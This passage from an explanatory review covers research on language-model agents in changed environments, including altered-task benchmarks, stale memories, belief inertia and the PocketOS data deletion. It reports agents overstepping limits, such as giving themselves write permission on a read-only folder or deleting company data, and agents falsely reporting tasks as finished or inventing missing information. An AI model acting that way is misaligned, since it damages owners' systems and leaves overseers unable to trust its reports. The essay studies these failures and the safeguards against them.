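1. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, attempts the original task several times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
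2. GPT-5.5 examines the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a writable folder or a particular version of a program.
3. It changes the computer's setup so that one of these assumptions is false. The instructions and the tests that grade the result stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one works and GPT-5.5 can still solve the task at least once.

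Nobody tells the agent about the change. Seven models made five attempts at each version of 345 tasks from three collections. These are their success rates on the easiest and hardest collections:

| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Endless Terminals: altered | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Terminal-Bench 2: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
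| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, but the best ones still solved most of them. GPT-5.5 had an advantage because AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve. Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lacked this advantage but adapted about as well on the easier collection. GPT-5.4-mini beat both on the original tasks in that collection but scored more than 12 points below them on the altered ones, so a high score in a familiar setting doesn't reliably predict how well an agent will adapt to a changed one.

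The size of the drop depends on how AGNI selects its tasks. It keeps only changes that break the original solution, so the figures don't show how often ordinary software updates would make an agent fail.

In each collection, the agents interacted with the altered component in more than 90 percent of attempts, so few failures happened because an agent never encountered the change. Singh and colleagues had a language model label how far the agent got in adapting to the change in each attempt on the easier collection. GPT-5.5 recognized that something was different in 80.6 percent of attempts, diagnosed the cause in 78.5 percent and revised its strategy in 77.5 percent. Grok-4.20 recognized a difference in 80.0 percent, but diagnosed the cause in only 55.3 percent and revised its strategy in 47.1 percent. The models that adapted badly were more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed.

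In another test, the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it. This recovered an average of 72 percent of the lost performance, so most of the difficulty was in working out what was wrong, although some agents failed even when they knew. More reasoning before each step also helped GPT-5.4-mini, whose success on altered tasks rose from 41.5 percent at the lowest setting to 61.9 percent at the highest, but Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium setting.

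An agent can score high on adaptation by doing something its owner would not want. In one of the paper's examples, the agent finds that a folder is read-only and can adapt by giving itself write permission. This is harmless in a test environment and often the right repair, but on a company's server somebody may have made the folder read-only on purpose. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while breaking operating rules, which their measure doesn't cover.

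### Broken tools and missing information

Agents adapt more easily when the problem is obvious. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 300 partly finished tasks, replaced the result of an important tool with an error and offered another tool that could do the same job. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.7 percent and GPT-5 in 76.3 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, did so in only 42.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in 44.3 percent and retried the broken tool in 24.3 percent. The test covers only the next action, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have finished.

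The same models did much worse when something was simply absent. Sun and colleagues made 400 tasks impossible in various ways and counted how often each model declined to attempt them:

| Why the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions contradict each other | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| A necessary tool is missing | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Necessary information is missing | 40% | 43% | 19% |

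When information was missing, the language models got no error message and often made up something plausible. A classical planner would report that no plan exists.

Extra tools also caused problems, much as extra facts did for Dennett's robots. Adding two to ten tools that looked suitable but were irrelevant reduced the share of GPT-5's complete plans that a judging model accepted from 77.3 to 55.4 percent. When GPT-5 only had to choose its next steps after seeing earlier results, the share accepted fell only from 85.3 to 78.7 percent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

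### Memories that later events make false

Agents that work with the same person for months also rely on stored notes, which go out of date like any other model. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and much later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant that understands both should stop recommending cycling. This is a ramification problem in ordinary conversation, because one change has a consequence that nobody states.

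The STALE test contains 400 such pairs of messages, placed among unrelated conversations in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). In half of the pairs, both messages concern the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one thing undermines an assumption about another, as the injury does. The researchers asked three kinds of question about each pair. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered this share correctly:

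| Question | Same thing changed | Another thing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| The user cycles every day, so how should they maintain the bike? | 30% | 14% |
| How should the user get to work this week? | 71% | 55% |

The low scores for the second question show that the model could often recognize an outdated fact when asked about it directly, yet accept the same fact when a request assumed it was true. Its overall score was 55.2 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent and GPT-4o-mini 8.7 percent.

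Separate memory systems, which store and retrieve notes for a model, helped little. The best existing one, LightMem, scored 17.8 percent. When the second message of a pair arrived, LightMem found the outdated note among its three closest matches in 60.5 percent of cases, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those notes for an update. When a note was not updated, both versions stayed in memory.

Some of the expected answers are debatable, even though experts reviewed every pair. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a hot, dry spell. Chao and colleagues take this to show that the user has moved, but the user could be on vacation. A model that remained unsure would lose points, so the scores may slightly exaggerate the problem.

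### Observations that the agent ignores

An agent can also act on an outdated belief just after receiving the correct information. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees a knife on a countertop and then goes looking for a knife. The paper calls this failure to update "belief inertia".

To investigate it, they collected 100 cases from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which trained agents had ignored a new observation. They stopped each agent at three points and asked it a yes-or-no question about the fact in the observation. The model's scores for the two possible answers provided a measure of its belief:

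> belief = (score for "yes" − score for "no", with the history) − (the same difference, without the history)

Subtracting the second difference removes any general tendency to answer yes or no to that question. The researchers then reversed the sign where the right answer was "no", so a positive number always meant a correct belief.

Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way. After acting, but before seeing the result, they had a strong but wrong expectation. Seeing the result corrected it slightly, but on average they still leaned the wrong way. If the box-fetching robot behaved like this, it would push the box, see that the box hadn't moved, and carry on as though it had.

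When Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the situation to the history, the agents formed correct beliefs and completed more tasks. This is good evidence that the wrong beliefs contributed to the failures. But the description also repeated the important fact just before the decision, which may have helped by making it more prominent. The researchers selected cases where an agent had already ignored something, so we can't tell from this experiment how common belief inertia is.

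### Finished tasks with wrong results

An agent that doesn't notice its mistake may report success. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, counted such reports on AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. Agents declared the task finished in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those, or 37 percent, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved.

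The confirmations were true, because the tool had saved the value the agent gave it, but they didn't show that the value was right. A program that checks only for error messages would have accepted all 393 runs.

Pakhomov and colleagues then studied what happens when another model takes over from an agent that has made a mistake. This is common in practice, because software often shortens or tidies an agent's history during a long task. They froze 319 runs after the agent had saved a wrong value and gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 four different versions of the history. The grid itself was identical each time. The table shows how many of the next two or three unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, were correct at the end:

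| What the history contains | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| The original mistake | 50% |
| The mistake and a note with no useful information | 51% |
| The mistake and a true note giving the correct value | 66% |
| A false record that the agent saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two versions both contain the right answer, but only the true note helped. The false record left the models worse off than the original mistake did. The models may have treated the square as finished and not returned to it, but that can't fully explain the loss, since most of it was on other squares. The two versions also differ in more than truth, because the note is a message from a user and the record looks like the agent's own action.

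In a second experiment, the researchers changed the world as well as the history. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and stopped 65 runs just after the agent had changed a database. They then either kept the change or removed it, and made the history report either success or failure. The two models finished this share of the tasks:

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
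|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

The models did better when the history was true, even if it reported that the action had failed. In tasks where the action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51 percent of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4 percent after a true report of success. Six more models were given the same test, and the overall pattern was statistically clear in six of the eight. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success messages were less specific, which may explain part of the difference.

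The researchers created these mismatches themselves. In the unaltered AppWorld runs, all 72 changes that the tools reported as successful were in the database. A confirmation may therefore be quite reliable evidence that an action happened, but much weaker evidence that it was the right one.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a language-model agent deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS. The relevant questions are what the agent assumed its command would affect, what its access token allowed, and how the company's backups worked.

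A deletion is safe only if nobody needs what it removes. A STRIPS operator could include that condition as a precondition, but a language-model agent's loop doesn't require the agent to check it. The agent checks what a command covers only if the model generates that step or another program requires it. The agent can do this simply by looking up what the target contains and which systems use it, then comparing that with the task.

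An access token is a code that a program presents to a service to show what the program may do. The service checks the token's permissions, not whether the task requires the action. If the token allows deletions throughout an account, an agent's mistaken belief about scope can directly cause data loss. With a token limited to test systems, the same mistake would produce an error message instead.

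Backups determine whether anyone can undo the deletion. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

| Class | Can anyone undo it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Yes, exactly | Creating a file |
| Compensable | Only partly, or at a cost | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | No | Deleting the only copy of some data |

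A command's name doesn't determine whether its effects can be undone. Deleting a database is recoverable if a complete copy exists elsewhere. But if the same command also deletes the backups, the deletion is irreversible, and an agent that assumes it can restore the data is wrong.

After the deletion, the agent wrote a "confession". The model generated this text from a record that already included the deletion, and it isn't evidence of what caused the command. A model can write a convincing admission that it guessed, whether or not guessing explains what it did. Investigators can use logs to check which commands the agent ran and what it had read beforehand. To find the cause, they could restore the earlier state in a safe copy and change one thing at a time, as Pakhomov and colleagues did in their experiments.

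### Measured effects of the remedies

Several of these studies also tried to fix the failures they found. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, went further and gave agents explicit rules about their environment that they could test and revise. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, recorded what each step of a task depended on. The table compares the remedies with similar agents that lacked them. The tests differ, so only the two figures in each row are comparable:

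| Remedy | Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on tasks that AGNI altered | Qwen3-8B, new altered tasks | 11.1% | 29.5% |
| Deciding which memories are outdated when new ones arrive | GPT-4o-mini, STALE | 8.7% | 68.0% |
| Instructions to predict, check and update | DeepSeek V3.2, unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks | 47.6% | 49.8% |
| Training to predict, check and update | Qwen2.5-3B, unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks | 70.8% | 79.1% |
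| Rules that the agent tests and revises | GPT-5.4, ALFWorld | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Recorded dependencies between steps | GPT-4o, share of avoidable costs saved | 28% | 100% |

In the first row, the comparison model had the same amount of training, but on unaltered tasks. Its success rose much more on the original tasks than on the altered ones, so the ability to adapt came from practice with changed environments rather than from practice alone, although 29.5 percent is still low.

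The memory system in the second row is CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues built. When a new message arrives, CUPMEM looks for stored facts that the message may affect, including facts on other subjects, and marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain. This made GPT-4o-mini much better at rejecting false assumptions. But GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM handled ordinary requests correctly in only 32 to 43 percent of cases, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without CUPMEM.

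The third and fourth rows come from the belief inertia study. At each step the model writes down what it expected, compares this with the observation and then updates a short description of the situation. This is a form of execution monitoring, except that the same model makes the prediction and judges the result. In the paper's formula, the model writes its expectation after receiving the observation, so the expectation isn't a true forecast. Prompting the model this way still worked better than asking it to reflect several times, which scored 46.3 percent and used more text.

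### Checking the world from outside the model

Another program can read the state of the world and correct the agent. The true note in Pakhomov and colleagues' study shows how much this might help when the checker knows the right answer. In a further experiment, a note containing only the correct value raised the share of correct squares by 11.7 points, while a note that identified the mistake without correcting it had no clear effect. A checker that can detect errors but not fix them may therefore help less than its designers expect, at least on this task.

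A checker can also correct the agent's record of what it has done. Chowdhury tested this in 120 runs with GPT-5 where the user changed the goal partway through. When the agent kept its partial work and its full history, it succeeded 11 percent of the time, no better than when it started over. When it kept the work but received only a statement of what was done and what remained, it succeeded 52 percent of the time. This fits Pakhomov and colleagues' results, since shortening a history is useful as long as the shortened version is accurate.

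Chowdhury's other experiments concern which partial results an agent should keep. Suppose an agent has filtered a list of hotels by location and then by rating, and the user asks for a different location. The rating results are now out of date because they came from the old list, even though the rating filter hasn't changed. GPT-4o often missed this when it had to judge each step separately. In the better design, the model only classifies the user's change, and an ordinary program follows the recorded dependencies to find every affected step. STRIPS used the same idea when it deleted derived facts that had lost their support. The method needs complete dependency records, and its perfect score in the table comes from 188 small artificial problems.

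Mistakes do less damage when an agent can undo its actions, but they are no less frequent. Zhai and colleagues describe an agent that responds to a changed goal by finding the first costly or irreversible action that no longer fits, undoing what it can from that point, and then continuing. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps. When an action can't already be undone, the designer has to either add a way to undo it or delay it until somebody approves it.

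None of these studies measures the effect of narrower permissions. The case for them doesn't depend on how well the model reasons, because a service will reject a command the agent isn't permitted to run, whatever the agent believes. Narrower permissions can block legitimate work, so somebody has to decide in advance which actions the task needs. They don't stop an agent from doing the wrong thing with the permissions it has.

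### Rules that an agent can test and revise

EvoBelief comes closest to giving a language-model agent the operators it lacks. The agent starts without any rules and writes them from experience. In ALFWorld it learned one about cooling things:

```
if    the object is in hand and the agent is at the open fridge
and   the agent cools the object with the fridge
then  the object becomes cool
```

The agent first suggested this rule after handling some bread and confirmed it later with a lettuce. Three tasks after that, it had to cool a mug while standing on the other side of the kitchen. Under the rule, cooling wouldn't work from there, so the agent went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. The comparison agent, which used the same model without learned rules, tried to cool the mug from where it stood and never recovered.

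When a result surprises EvoBelief's agent, the agent proposes a rule, but it can't use the rule for planning until the rule has predicted correctly in separate episodes, with different objects and in independent tests. Later failures narrow or remove the rule. Unlike Stern and Juba's cautious learner, EvoBelief's agent learns by experimenting, and its rules can still be wrong.

The most relevant test for changing conditions uses a small grid world, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. After 20 episodes, a different key opens the door, and nobody tells the agent. The two hardest versions also have strange rules, such as a box that the agent can lift only when the door is shut. After the switch, the share of episodes EvoBelief solved rose from 62 to 95 percent in one of these versions and from 78 to 82 percent in the other. The comparison agent solved almost none. On new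 random layouts, EvoBelief solved 69.6 percent of episodes and the comparison agent 1.3 percent.

These differences are large, but the environments favor the method because they are text simulations that report results clearly, and a failed experiment wastes only a few steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real settings would require statistical tests for random outcomes, and limits or human approval for dangerous experiments. For example, an agent shouldn't run a deletion command on a company's database to find out what it deletes.

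### Where the comparison with planners breaks down

A planner's assumptions are visible in its operators and initial state, or in the definition of classical planning. We can read the GOTHRU operator and see that it has no condition about locks. When researchers say that a language-model agent "assumed" a folder was writable, they are inferring this from its behavior. The model may have stored information about read-only folders that it didn't use in that run but would use in another.

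Classical planners and language-model agents also respond differently to correct information. If a classical planner is told that the box is in R3, every plan it makes from then on will start with the box in R3. A language-model agent may ignore the same fact, as the agent that saw the knife did. Its response can also depend on whether the fact appears in a user's note or in a record of its own action, whereas a theorem prover draws the same conclusions from a statement regardless of its source.

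On the other hand, a planner can't use an action that nobody has described. If the box-fetching robot has no operator for unlocking doors, it can only look for another route or stop. A language-model agent may find a key, take the door off its hinges or ask somebody for help. This is why the best models could solve most of AGNI's altered tasks without anyone preparing them for the changes. But a missing operator also limits the damage a planner can do, and it doesn't limit an agent that can write its own commands.

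Repairs differ for the same reason. Once GOTHRU has a condition about locks, the planner has to satisfy it, whereas adding "check that the door is unlocked" to an agent's instructions only makes the check more likely. If the check is essential, a program outside the model has to enforce it.
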